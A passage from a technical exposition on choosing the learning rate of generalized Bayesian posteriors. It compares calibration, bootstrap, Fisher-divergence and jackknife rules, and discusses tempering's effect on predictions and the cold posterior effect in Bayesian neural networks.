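A harder objection to answer is that the right learning rate depends on the purpose of the analysis. The same data can call for $\eta=1$ if the analyst wants averaged forecasts and $\eta=0.4$ if the analyst wants a good regression function. But a Bayesian posterior is supposed to serve every purpose, since it represents what the analyst believes. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that the rate depends on the purpose. They argue that beliefs based on a wrong model are adequate only in some respects, so the analyst should say which ones matter.

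Changing the learning rate is not enough for other purposes, such as minimizing absolute error. The best predictor for absolute error may differ from the best one for squared error, and Grünwald and van Ommen know of no general way to make one posterior concentrate on both. An analyst who wants the smallest absolute error should therefore use a Gibbs posterior with that loss, and can let SafeBayes choose its rate.

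## How can the rate be set so that stated uncertainty is honest?

SafeBayes looks for a rate at which individual hypotheses predict well. An analyst who reports 95% credible intervals has a different aim, which is for the intervals to contain the best-in-class value $\theta^*$ in 95% of data sets. With one parameter and a large sample, this aim determines the rate. The generalized posterior has variance $1/(\eta nV)$, and the estimate at its center has the sandwich variance $\Lambda/(nV^2)$, with $V$ again for the curvature of the expected log loss and $\Lambda$ for the variance of the score. The two agree when

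$$\eta=\frac V\Lambda .$$

In the normal example, where the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, this rate is the 1/4 found earlier. At η = 1/16, the intervals would be twice as wide as necessary.

An analyst who doesn't know the true distribution has to estimate this ratio or find another way to reach it. Three rules proposed between 2017 and 2019 give different answers even in this simple example.

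### Matching the information gained

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, start from how much an observation should change the analyst's beliefs. They measure the change with the Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior:

$$I_\eta(x)=\int\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x)-\frac{d}{d\theta}\log\pi(\theta)\right)^2\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

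The log posterior is the log prior plus $\eta\log p_\theta(x)$ and a constant. The slopes therefore differ by η times the slope of the log likelihood, and $I_\eta(x)=\eta^2I_1(x)$. Holmes and Walker choose η so that the generalized update gains as much from the real data, on average, as the standard update would gain if the best-in-class hypothesis were true:

$$\eta=\left\{\frac{\mathbf{E}_{\theta^*}[I_1(X)]}{\mathbf{E}^*[I_1(X)]}\right\}^{1/2}.$$

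The numerator is an average over the best hypothesis in the model, and the denominator is an average over the true distribution. In practice, the analyst replaces the best hypothesis with the maximum likelihood hypothesis and the true distribution with the observed data.

In the normal example, the slope of the log likelihood is $x-\theta$. If the prior is $N(\theta^*,v)$, averaging the squared slope over the prior gives $I_1(x)=(x-\theta^*)^2+v$. The mean of $(x-\theta^*)^2$ is 1 under the best-in-class hypothesis and 4 under the truth, so

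$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{1+v}{4+v}}.$$

The rate is close to 0.5 for a very narrow prior, 0.63 for $v=1$, and 0.89 for $v=10$, and it approaches 1 as the prior widens. If the prior is centered elsewhere, the squared distance from $\theta^*$ adds to both the numerator and the denominator, which also pushes the rate toward 1. A wide prior includes many values of $\theta$ far from the data, where the slope is steep however noisy the data are, so the extra noise has little effect on the average.

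The rule never reaches 1/4, because it equates amounts of information instead of comparing the posterior's width with how much the estimate varies. According to *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods* (2021), Holmes and Walker prove that their rate tends to 1 when the model is correct, but offer only empirical evidence for when it is wrong.

### Matching a bootstrap

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, compare the posterior with the results of a bootstrap, which perturbs the data many times to see how much an estimate changes. Their version gives the observations random weights, finds the parameter value with the smallest weighted loss, and repeats this with new weights. In the normal example, each repetition produces a weighted mean of the observations.

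In large samples, these estimates have approximately the sandwich covariance, whose inverse is $nV\Lambda^{-1}V$. The inverse covariance of the generalized posterior is $\eta nV$. With several parameters, usually no single η makes the two matrices equal, so the rule equates their traces (the sums of their diagonal entries):

$$\eta=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(V\Lambda^{-1}V)}{\operatorname{tr}(V)} .$$

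The analyst can skip the bootstrap and estimate $V$ and Λ from averages over the data at the maximum likelihood estimate. With one parameter, the formula reduces to $V/\Lambda$. In the normal example, $V=1$ and the estimate of Λ is $s^2$, the average squared distance of the observations from their mean, so the rule gives $\eta=1/s^2$. With a flat prior, the 95% interval is then $\bar x\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt n$, the usual large-sample confidence interval for a mean. At $n=100$ it contains $\theta^*$ in about 94.6% of data sets.

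The calculation requires a loss with useful second derivatives. For a median, the loss $|\theta-x|$ consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero except at the corner. Averaging these derivatives over the data gives a curvature of zero, and the formula fails. The expected loss is still curved, because each small change in θ moves it past some of the observations. If the data come from $N(\theta^*,4)$, the curvature is about 0.40 and Λ is 1, so the right rate is 0.40. To use the rule here, an analyst would have to separately estimate the density of the data near the median.

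### Adjusting the rate until the coverage is right

Syring and Martin (2019) aim at coverage directly. Measuring real coverage would take many new data sets from the true distribution, so their calibration algorithm uses the observed data in place of that distribution:

1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ from the observed data. It stands in for $\theta^*$.
2. Draw many bootstrap samples, each consisting of $n$ observations picked from the data with replacement.
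3. At the current η, compute a generalized posterior from each sample and check whether its 95% credible region contains $\hat\theta$.
4. Raise η if more than 95% of the regions contain it, and lower η if fewer do. Repeat until the share is close to 95%.

If $\hat c(\eta_t)$ is the share at step $t$, the update is

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+k_t\{\hat c(\eta_t)-0.95\}.$$

The step sizes $k_t$ shrink, but slowly enough that the search can still reach a distant rate.

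In the normal example with a flat prior, the bootstrap means vary around $\bar x$ with variance $s^2/n$, and each interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{\eta n}$ to either side of its bootstrap mean. The share of intervals that contain $\bar x$ is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $1.96/(s\sqrt\eta)$ of zero. For $s=2$, this is 67% at η = 1 and 99.8% at η = 0.1. It is 95% at η = 1/4, so the algorithm settles on that value.

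The algorithm doesn't use derivatives of the loss, but it has to compute a posterior for each bootstrap sample at each rate it tries, which can mean thousands of posteriors. It has a good record in simulations, but Wu and Martin noted in 2020 that no one had formally proved that it gives valid uncertainty.

### What SafeBayes does in the same example

With a flat prior, the posterior after $i-1$ observations is normal with mean $\bar x_{i-1}$ and variance $1/(\eta(i-1))$. The expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn from it, on the next observation, is

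$$\tfrac12\log2\pi+\tfrac12(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2+\frac{1}{2\eta(i-1)} .$$

SafeBayes adds these up from the second observation onward and picks the η with the smallest total. Only the last term contains η, and it falls as η rises, so SafeBayes always picks the largest candidate rate, however noisy the data are. The I version scores only the posterior mean, which doesn't depend on η here, so all rates tie and the tie-breaking rule again selects the largest.

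Spreading the posterior around the sample mean makes a randomly drawn hypothesis predict worse. The spread helps the analyst only by showing how far the sample mean may be from $\theta^*$, which the score does not measure.

The table below compares the rules at $n=100$ and a true variance of 4. It leaves out the prior's small effect on the posterior itself.

| Rule | Rate | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
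|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes, flat prior, rates up to 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker, prior variance 10 | 0.89 | 70% |
| Holmes and Walker, prior variance 1 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | about 0.25 | about 95% |
| Syring and Martin's calibration | about 0.25 | about 95% |

Wu and Martin simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several sample sizes and true variances in this model. All four rules did well when the assumed variance was close to the true one. As the gap grew, coverage under SafeBayes and under Holmes and Walker's rule quickly fell to unacceptable levels, while coverage under the other two rules stayed at 95%.

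### A comparison in linear regression

The ranking changed when Wu and Martin moved to a regression with four coefficients. The model assumes normal errors with one unknown variance, but in the main experiment the standard deviation of the errors depends on the first covariate. It is 1 for the 5% of observations where that covariate is highest. For the middle 90% and the lowest 5%, respectively, it is 0.5 and 0.25 in the mild version, 0.25 and 0.05 in the intermediate version, and 0.1 and 0.01 in the severe version.

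For each version and sample size, Wu and Martin generated 1,000 data sets and recorded how often the 95% credible region for all four coefficients together contained the true values:

| Error pattern | Sample size | Calibration | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon, Holmes and Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| | 200 | 93% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| | 400 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
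| Intermediate | 100 | 95% | 90% | 89% | 76% |
| | 200 | 95% | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| | 400 | 94% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Severe | 100 | 98% | 87% | 80% | 38% |
| | 200 | 95% | 86% | 79% | 53% |
| | 400 | 95% | 84% | 81% | 69% |

The bootstrap-based rule, which worked well in the normal example, was the worst here. Under the severe pattern with 100 observations, it picked an average rate of 2.45, which made the posterior narrower than under standard Bayes. Calibration picked an average of 0.54. A likely reason is that almost all the noise comes from about five of the 100 observations, so the data give a poor estimate of Λ. The formula inverts that estimate, so an estimate that is too small in any direction gives an inverse that is too large. Consistent with this explanation, the bootstrap rule's average rate fell to 1.25 with 400 observations.

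The accuracy of the coefficient estimates hardly depended on the rule. In this experiment the posterior was centered in about the right place, and the rate changed only its width.

In a second experiment, the errors were independent of the covariates and came from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. Wu and Martin used 5, 4 and 3 degrees of freedom, with fewer degrees making extreme values more common. Calibration, SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's rule had coverage between 94% and 97% in every case. The bootstrap rule's coverage was again too low, at 81% in the worst case (3 degrees of freedom and 100 observations) and 89% with 400 observations.

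This experiment is a fairly easy test of the rules. The model estimates the error variance from the data, and when the errors are independent of the covariates, that estimate is enough to give the coefficients roughly the right uncertainty at η = 1, so any rule that stays near 1 will do well. The same is true of the other cases where Wu and Martin found that all four rules worked, such as skewed errors or errors whose variance changed independently of the covariates. The main evidence for calibration is therefore the first experiment, where the size of the errors depended on a covariate.

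### Why one number cannot repair a matrix

Even a perfect estimate of $V$ and Λ would not solve the problem with several parameters. Suppose an analyst estimates two means from independent measurements and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 1 and 4. Then

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The interval for the first mean has correct coverage at η = 1, and the interval for the second has it at η = 1/4. The learning rate multiplies the whole log likelihood, so lowering it widens both intervals by the same factor. The trace formula gives $\eta=(1+\tfrac14)/2=0.625$. At that rate, the 95% interval for the first mean has 98.7% coverage and the one for the second has 78.5%, and more data do not bring either closer to 95%.

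Calibrating a joint region for both means gives a rate of about 0.36. The region then has 95% coverage, but the separate intervals have 99.9% coverage for the first mean and only 90% for the second. The rate also depends on the chosen level, since calibrating a 50% region gives about 0.46. An analyst who wants at least 95% coverage for each mean has to use a rate of 0.25, which makes the interval for the first mean twice as wide as necessary.

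The same arithmetic applies to quantities that combine the parameters. If $g$ is the vector of weights that defines the quantity, its interval needs the rate

$$\eta_g=\frac{g^\top V^{-1}g}{g^\top V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}g}.$$

For the sum of the two means, this is $2/5$. The right rate therefore depends on which quantity the analyst reports, even if the data, model and loss stay the same.

### A more cautious compromise

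Onizuka's *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* looks for a better single rate. It takes the two normal distributions that matter in large samples, the one with the sandwich covariance and the generalized posterior, and picks the η that brings their log densities' slopes as close together as possible. A matrix $M$ determines how much a mismatch in each direction counts. Apart from a constant, the measure of mismatch is

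$$\eta^2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda M)-2\eta\operatorname{tr}(VM),\qquad\text{so the best rate is}\qquad \eta=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(VM)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda M)} .$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, the rate is $\operatorname{tr}(V)/\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, or 0.4 for the two means. Coverage is then 99.8% for the first and 88% for the second. The bootstrap rule averages the reciprocals of the two variances, so a precisely measured mean can raise the rate. Onizuka's rule takes the reciprocal of the average variance, which gives the noisy mean more influence. Onizuka proves that this rule never gives a higher rate than the bootstrap rule. It also avoids inverting the estimate of $\Lambda$.

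Another choice, $M=V^{-1}$, gives the rate that minimizes the KL divergence from the sandwich distribution to the generalized posterior. This rate can be higher than the one from the bootstrap rule. With one parameter, every choice of $M$ gives the same rate, $V/\Lambda$.

Onizuka repeated Wu and Martin's regression experiment with 1,000 data sets per setting. At 100, 400 and 1,000 observations, coverage was 92%, 94% and 92% under the identity-matrix version, and 45%, 72% and 79% under the bootstrap rule. The paper describes the errors as the mild pattern, but they appear to follow the severe one. For the paper's loss, the formula implies a rate of about 1.7 under the mild pattern and 4.9 under the severe pattern, and the average rate reported at 1,000 observations is 5.2.

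The rules can choose quite different rates on real data. Onizuka applied them to the prices of 88 houses in the Boston area, where larger houses vary more in price. On a scale where a standard normal model has a rate of 1, the bootstrap rule chose about 0.82, the identity-matrix rule 0.48 and calibration 0.37. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so we can't tell from this example which rule is best. Calibration took 132 seconds, and the other rules took less than 0.2 seconds each.

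The theory behind these formulas assumes independent observations, smooth losses and samples large enough for both distributions to be close to normal. Under these conditions, the estimated rate converges to its target, but this does not guarantee 95% coverage when there are several parameters, because the target is a compromise among them.

### A separate rate for each question

*Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) chooses the rate for one quantity, such as a coefficient, that the analyst names in advance. Other quantities may need different rates. The method picks the rate at which the posterior's uncertainty about that quantity matches how much its posterior mean would vary between data sets. It estimates this variation from how much the posterior mean would move if each observation counted slightly more or less.

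A standard identity makes this cheap to compute. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on observation $i$ and $g(\theta)$ is the quantity of interest, then increasing that observation's weight changes the posterior mean of $g$ at the rate $-\eta\,\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the posterior covariance between $g(\theta)$ and $\ell_i(\theta)$. The estimated variance of the posterior mean between data sets is

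$$W=\eta^2\sum_{i=1}^n(\xi_i-\bar\xi)^2 .$$

The analyst computes $W$ and the posterior variance $U$ of the same quantity at a trial rate, then multiplies the trial rate by $U/W$. If the posterior is too narrow, $U$ is smaller than $W$, so the rate falls.

In the normal example with a flat prior, $U=1/(\eta n)$. The covariance between θ and the loss $(x_i-\theta)^2/2$ is $-(x_i-\bar x)/(\eta n)$, so $W=s^2/n$. The new rate is

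$$\eta\cdot\frac{1/(\eta n)}{s^2/n}=\frac1{s^2},$$

whatever the trial rate was. In this example, one step leads to the same answer as the bootstrap rule. For other models, Tanaka proves that a single step converges to the right rate as data accumulate.

The method uses only the loss values, so it also works for a median. Tanaka's proof covers convex losses with corners if the expected loss is smoothly curved at its minimum. Under some further conditions, the intervals reach their stated coverage in large samples. The proof does not cover joint regions, and it requires the posterior simulations to be accurate enough. Adding more steps does not always help.

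Tanaka tested the method for the first coefficient under the severe error pattern from Wu and Martin's regression, rescaled to an average error variance of 1. This coefficient needs a rate of about 0.27. The other three need exactly 1, because the part of each covariate that identifies its coefficient is independent of the first covariate, and so of the size of the errors. At the rate of 0.53 that calibration chose in Wu and Martin's experiment, 95% intervals in large samples would therefore cover the first coefficient about 84% of the time and each of the others about 99% of the time. Their joint 95% region did not show this difference.

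Coverage for the first coefficient over 1,000 data sets was as follows:

| Rule | 100 observations | 800 observations |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes, rates up to 10 | 30.7% | 26.4% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 53.9% | 67.9% |
| Onizuka's rule, identity matrix | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Calibration for this coefficient | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| Onizuka's rule, weights for this coefficient | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Tanaka's method, one step | 92.9% | 95.6% |

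The last three rules all target the same rate, so the choice of target matters far more than the method of estimating it. In median regression, Tanaka's method was less reliable than calibration, with coverage between 90% and 94% after one step, compared with about 95% for calibration. Tanaka's method needs only two posteriors, while calibration typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000. The difference in running time was smaller than these counts suggest, and calibration was faster with 800 observations in the regression above.

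The SafeBayes figures need some care because coverage was only 51% to 54% even when the model was correct. The prior was nearly flat and the search allowed rates up to 10, so the problem from the normal example recurred and was worse. At η = 10, a 95% interval under a correct model has about 46% coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen's version keeps the rate at or below 1, which avoids this particular failure.

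### Learning the rate from held-out data

Lee and colleagues treat the learning rate η as an unknown with its own prior. They split the data, compute the generalized posterior from the training part, and use the held-out part to update the prior on η. This gives a distribution over η, so the analyst can carry that uncertainty into the final answer. The same method can learn other settings of the loss along with η.

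There are two ways to score a rate. For estimating parameters, the score is the joint probability that the training posterior assigns to all held-out observations. For prediction, it is the product of the probabilities that the training posterior assigns to each held-out observation separately. The two scores can give very different rates in the normal example.

With unlimited held-out data, the joint score picks the rate at which the training posterior has the highest density at $\theta^*$. Under a flat prior, the log of that density is $\tfrac12\log\eta-\tfrac12\eta n(\bar x-\theta^*)^2$ plus a constant, so the best rate is

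$$\eta=\frac{1}{n(\bar x-\theta^*)^2}.$$

With 100 training observations, this is 4 if the sample mean misses $\theta^*$ by 0.05, 1/4 if it misses by 0.2, and 1/16 if it misses by 0.4. The sample mean's real standard deviation is 0.2. The score adapts the posterior to the error in one training sample, whereas coverage depends on the errors across many samples. With limited held-out data, the joint score depends on those data only through their mean. A single mean provides little information about the best rate, which is a good reason to report a distribution for η instead of one value.

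The separate score is best when the forecasts have the right variance. The forecast for one observation has variance $1+1/(\eta n)$, while the real observations vary around the sample mean with a variance of about 4. The best rate is therefore about $1/(3n)$, or 0.003 with 100 observations. At this rate, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about 1.7, although the estimate's real error is typically 0.2. An analyst who chooses η for its forecasts can therefore get intervals for the parameter that are nearly nine times too wide.

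Both scores assume that the held-out observations come from the same distribution as the data the analyst wants to understand. Lee and colleagues study how the distribution over η changes as the held-out sample grows and the training data stay fixed. This does not show whether the resulting intervals have the right coverage over repeated training samples.

### A check that cannot see the rate

Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, a common test of whether simulated data resemble the real data. For each η on a grid, the analyst draws a hypothesis from the generalized posterior, simulates a new data set from it, and computes the log likelihood of the new data. The p-value is the probability that this log likelihood is lower than the log likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean. A small p-value means the model fits the real data worse than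 it fits its own simulations. The analyst then uses the smallest η whose p-value is at least 0.10.

As Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, recounts, Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results for a complex model of how word meanings change over time. They called the approach exploratory and did not test it on simple models. Le proves that in linear regression with normal errors, a known variance $\sigma_0^2$ and a flat prior, the p-value is

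$$P\!\left(\chi^2_n>\frac{\text{RSS}}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

for every η. RSS is the sum of squared residuals from the ordinary least-squares fit, and $\chi^2_n$ is a sum of $n$ squared standard normal variables.

Under a flat prior, the p-value does not depend on η. The analyst measures the simulated data's residuals from the hypothesis that produced them, so their distribution is the same whichever hypothesis it was. The real data's residuals are measured from the posterior mean, which does not move with η. In the normal example with 100 observations and a true variance of 4, the residual sum of squares is about 396 and the p-value is practically zero at every rate, so the check detects that the model is wrong but the rule cannot select any η. If the true variance is 0.25, the p-value is close to 1 at every rate, so the rule picks the lowest rate on the grid, although honest intervals need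 η = 4.

When the analyst also estimates the variance, using the standard reference prior, which treats all scales equally, the posterior for the variance scales with RSS, and RSS cancels out of the comparison. The p-value then depends only on the sample size, the number of coefficients and η, so the analyst could calculate the chosen rate before collecting any data. Le's calculations show that this is usually the lowest rate on the grid. In simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, the chosen rate was 0.1, and 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations. These intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1 or from a rate chosen on held-out data.

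An informative prior makes the p-value depend on both η and the data, but Le notes that this mostly reflects disagreement between the prior and the data, not a wrong likelihood. The proof covers only normal linear models with these priors and does not contradict the results on word meanings. An analyst with a model of this kind can take the proof as a warning and plot the p-value against η in advance to see whether the data could influence the choice of η.

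### Data that are not independent

Calibration, the bootstrap rule, Onizuka's rule and the basic version of Tanaka's method all estimate variation by treating observations as independent draws from one distribution. If the observations are dependent, these methods can understate uncertainty even when they otherwise work.

Suppose someone records each of the 100 observations in the normal example twice. The sample mean still has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the analyst sees 200 observations with a variance of about 4, so the rules again give η = 1/4. The posterior variance is then $1/(0.25\times200)=0.02$, half the sample mean's real variance of 0.04, and the 95% interval has about 83% coverage. Setting η = 1/8 would make the two variances equal.

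An analyst who knows which observations belong together can fix this by treating each group as one unit. Tanaka adds up the losses within each group before computing the covariances, and proves that the resulting rate converges to the right one as the number of independent groups grows. The duplicated data form 100 groups of two, and the method gives a rate of 1/8. The proof does not extend to data without independent groups, such as a single long time series in which every observation depends on earlier ones.

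## Does down-weighting the likelihood improve predictions?

A learning rate that gives honest intervals for a parameter may do almost nothing for forecasts of new data. An analyst who forecasts the next observation doesn't know which hypothesis is best, and each hypothesis also treats the observation as partly random. If hypothesis $\theta$ gives the observation mean $m_\theta$ and variance $v_\theta$, the variance of the predictive distribution is the sum of two parts:

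$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{new}})=\mathbf{E}_\theta[v_\theta]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta(m_\theta).$$

A lower η spreads the posterior over more hypotheses, which increases the second part. It doesn't change the randomness that each hypothesis predicts.

In the normal example, the model assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. With 100 observations, a flat prior and a posterior centered at the true mean of 0, the forecast variance is $1+1/(100\eta)$. The true probability of an observation above 3 is 6.7%.

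| Learning rate | Posterior standard deviation of θ | Coverage of the 95% interval for θ | Forecast variance | Forecast probability of an observation above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 67% | 1.01 | 0.14% |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 95% | 1.04 | 0.16% |
| 1/10 | 0.32 | 99.8% | 1.10 | 0.21% |
| 1/100 | 1 | almost 100% | 2 | 1.7% |
| 1/300 | 1.7 | almost 100% | 4 | 6.7% |

At η = 1/4 the interval for θ has the right coverage, but the forecast is still too narrow. A 95% prediction interval contains the next observation about 68% of the time, compared with 67% at η = 1. The forecast in the last row is right only because the posterior gives 100 observations the weight of a third of one. With 10,000 observations, the analyst would have to lower η to 1/30,000 to get the same forecast.

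### Why the rate stops mattering in large samples

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that in a wide range of models, the difference between the predictive distribution at rate η and the forecast of the single best-fitting hypothesis $\hat\theta$ shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This convergence is uniform over any fixed range of rates that excludes zero and infinity.

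The proof has two main conditions. Parameter values close to the best-in-class value $\theta^*$ must give similar forecasts, and the posterior must concentrate around $\theta^*$, with $\hat\theta$ approaching it too. The model does not have to be correct. Under these conditions, with high probability,

$$d_{\text{TV}}\big(p_{\hat\theta},\,p_\eta\big)\le2\max\big\{\varepsilon_n+e^{-Cn\eta\varepsilon_n^2/M},\ \nu_n\big\}.$$

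The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any event. On the right, $\varepsilon_n$ measures how tightly the posterior concentrates, $\nu_n$ measures how far the forecast of $\hat\theta$ is from that of $\theta^*$, $M$ converts distances between parameters into distances between forecasts, and $C$ is a positive constant. Both $\varepsilon_n$ and $\nu_n$ go to zero.

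The argument uses the fact that the distance from an average forecast to a target is at most a suitable average of the individual distances. Nearly all the posterior weight is on hypotheses close to $\theta^*$, and their forecasts are close to its forecast. The other hypotheses may have very different forecasts, but they have too little weight to change the average much. Changing η changes how fast the posterior concentrates, but it still concentrates around $\theta^*$.

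In the normal example with 100 observations, lowering η from 1 to 1/4 changes the forecast probability of any event by at most about 0.7 percentage points. The largest error in any event's forecast probability is about 32 percentage points at η = 1 and 31 at η = 1/4. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot fix miscalibrated forecasts, because even the best hypothesis in the model gives miscalibrated forecasts. They mention a 2021 proposal by Wu and Martin to temper each hypothesis's forecast as well. At η = 1/4, this would turn $N(\theta,1)$ into $N(\theta,4)$ and raise the forecast probability of an observation above 3 to about 6.8%.

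The same theorem covers Gibbs posteriors if their parameters label forecasts and the posterior concentrates.

### The simulations

McLatchie and colleagues first simulated 1,000 data sets from a standard normal distribution, using a correct model and rates from 0.01 to 100. Forecast error was almost constant above a threshold that seemed to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. For a flat prior, they also derived the average KL divergence from the truth to the forecast:

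$$\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac1{\eta n}\Big)+\frac{1+1/n}{2\,\{1+1/(\eta n)\}}-\tfrac12.$$

This is smallest at η = 1, but only by a small margin. With 100 observations, it is 0.00498 at η = 1, 0.00519 at η = 1/4 and 0.00500 for the single best-fitting hypothesis.

They then drew the data from a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal model. Some values of η did better in small samples, but the differences disappeared as the sample grew. The error remained because no hypothesis in the model had heavy enough tails.

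A regression experiment had five covariates, four of them with real effects. Half the responses were unrelated to the covariates and varied only slightly around zero. Again, the choice of η hardly affected forecasts in larger samples. Grünwald and van Ommen's wrong-model experiment had a similar design but used 50 or 100 covariates, and there η mattered a great deal. With only five, the posterior has much less room to move to bad hypotheses.

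### Where the rate still matters

With few observations, the forecast depends on how much weight the prior keeps. McLatchie and colleagues show that if a narrow prior is centered on the true value, a small η gives clearly better forecasts at first. With a bad prior, the same η would make forecasts worse. A smaller η also lowers the effective sample size. In Le's simulations, the prediction intervals were too wide because an η of 0.1 reduced the 80 observations to the equivalent of eight.

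Rare events can make η matter in larger samples too. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of runs and an analyst gives its failure rate a uniform prior. About 37% of the time, 100 runs produce no failures. After such a sequence, the forecast probability of failure on the next run is

$$\frac1{2+100\eta},$$

or about 1% at η = 1 and 3.7% at η = 1/4. The best-fitting hypothesis gives it a probability of zero. These forecasts differ by less than four percentage points, so a theorem about absolute differences can treat them as close. For a decision that depends on whether the risk is zero, 1% or 4%, they are not close.

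Models with many parameters need more data before η has little effect on their predictions. In linear regression with a flat prior and $k$ coefficients, uncertainty about the coefficients adds roughly $k/(\eta n)$ times the noise variance to the forecast variance. With 1,000 observations and five coefficients, this adds 0.5% of the noise variance at η = 1 and 2% at η = 1/4. With 100 coefficients, it adds 10% and 40%.

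The theorem does not apply if the posterior does not concentrate. In the earlier example with infinitely many clues, enough tempering improves classification but makes the forecast probabilities worse, because the mixture of bad hypotheses had a lower log loss than the best hypothesis. With the two tied coins, tempering improves the forecasts because it keeps the weights closer to equal. An equal mixture of the two coins gives heads its true probability.

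A rate that shrinks too fast also prevents the posterior from concentrating. McLatchie and colleagues extend their result to rates that fall as the sample size $n$ grows, as long as they fall no faster than $\log(n)/n$. A rate proportional to $1/n$ keeps the effective sample size constant, so the rate continues to affect forecasts however large $n$ becomes.

### Neural networks that predict better with a sharper posterior

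Bayesian neural networks predicted better when the data counted for more than under standard Bayes, the opposite of what tempering for misspecification would suggest. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and forecasts by averaging many networks drawn from the posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised this posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. A "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1, which makes the data count for more. They applied the power to the prior as well as the likelihood.

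The researchers tested two networks. The first, ResNet-20, sorted small pictures from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The second classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. All weights had independent standard normal priors. The researchers sampled networks by following the gradient of the log posterior while adding random noise, then averaged the predictions of 27 networks for the images and seven for the reviews.

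On the images, both accuracy and log loss improved clearly once $T$ was below 0.1. The average forecast at $T=1$ was worse than that of a single conventionally trained network, but it was better than the single network even at $T=0.0001$, which counts each observation 10,000 times. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cold posteriors also improved two measures of how well the forecast probabilities matched the outcomes.

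Wenzel and colleagues then looked for errors in their sampling. On small networks with artificial data generated so that $T=1$ is optimal, their method's results were best at $T=1$ and agreed with those of a more exact sampler. Lower temperatures still gave better predictions when they changed how many observations each sampling step used. They also estimated how well an infinite number of sampled networks would predict at $T=1$, and the estimate was still worse than the results at lower temperatures. Many earlier papers had already used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

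### Competing explanations

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the effect to a wrong likelihood. Benchmark designers often keep only images whose labels are clear. Suppose they keep an image only if $S$ people independently agree on its label. The probability of agreement on label $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^S,$$

which is the original likelihood raised to the power $S$. With three labelers, a hypothesis that gives a label 90% instead of 60% gains a factor of about 3.4 over its rival, not 1.5. A cold posterior with $T$ near $1/S$ would therefore be close to standard Bayes for the way people really built the data set. The match is approximate because an exact analysis would also use the discarded images.

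Data augmentation is another possible cause. Programmers often flip or crop each image at random during training, so the network is trained on many versions of it, but the likelihood counts it only once. The versions contain more information than one image but less than the same number of independent images, so the right count lies somewhere in between. A third possible cause is the prior. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their prior, a typical one put almost all the images into the same few classes. The influence of such a prior fades slowly if the network has about as many weights as there are observations. The effect was also stronger in larger networks, and changing the prior's variance did not remove it.

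Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested these explanations separately. They produced the effect by artificially selecting clearly labeled data, but did not find it in a real curated data set. Data augmentation alone could also produce it. Turning augmentation off removed the effect from the image experiment, but the film-review experiment showed it without any augmentation.

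Noci and colleagues tested whether the prior causes the cold posterior effect by training networks on random subsets of the data. If a bad prior is responsible, the effect should be stronger in small subsets, where the prior has more influence. Under the curation theory, the best temperature should be the same at every size. They found that the effect was strongly linked to the prior, but concluded that it has several possible causes and that no simple fix is likely to remove it in every case.

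Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialized processors to run a more exact sampler and found no cold posterior effect without data augmentation. This does not show that inaccurate sampling caused the effect, because turning off augmentation also removed it under the original sampler. Adlam and colleagues found that cold posteriors helped in a regression model with an exact formula for the posterior when the model overestimated the noise. The normal example with a true variance of 0.25 is similar, since the rate it needs, η = 4, is a likelihood temperature of 1/4.

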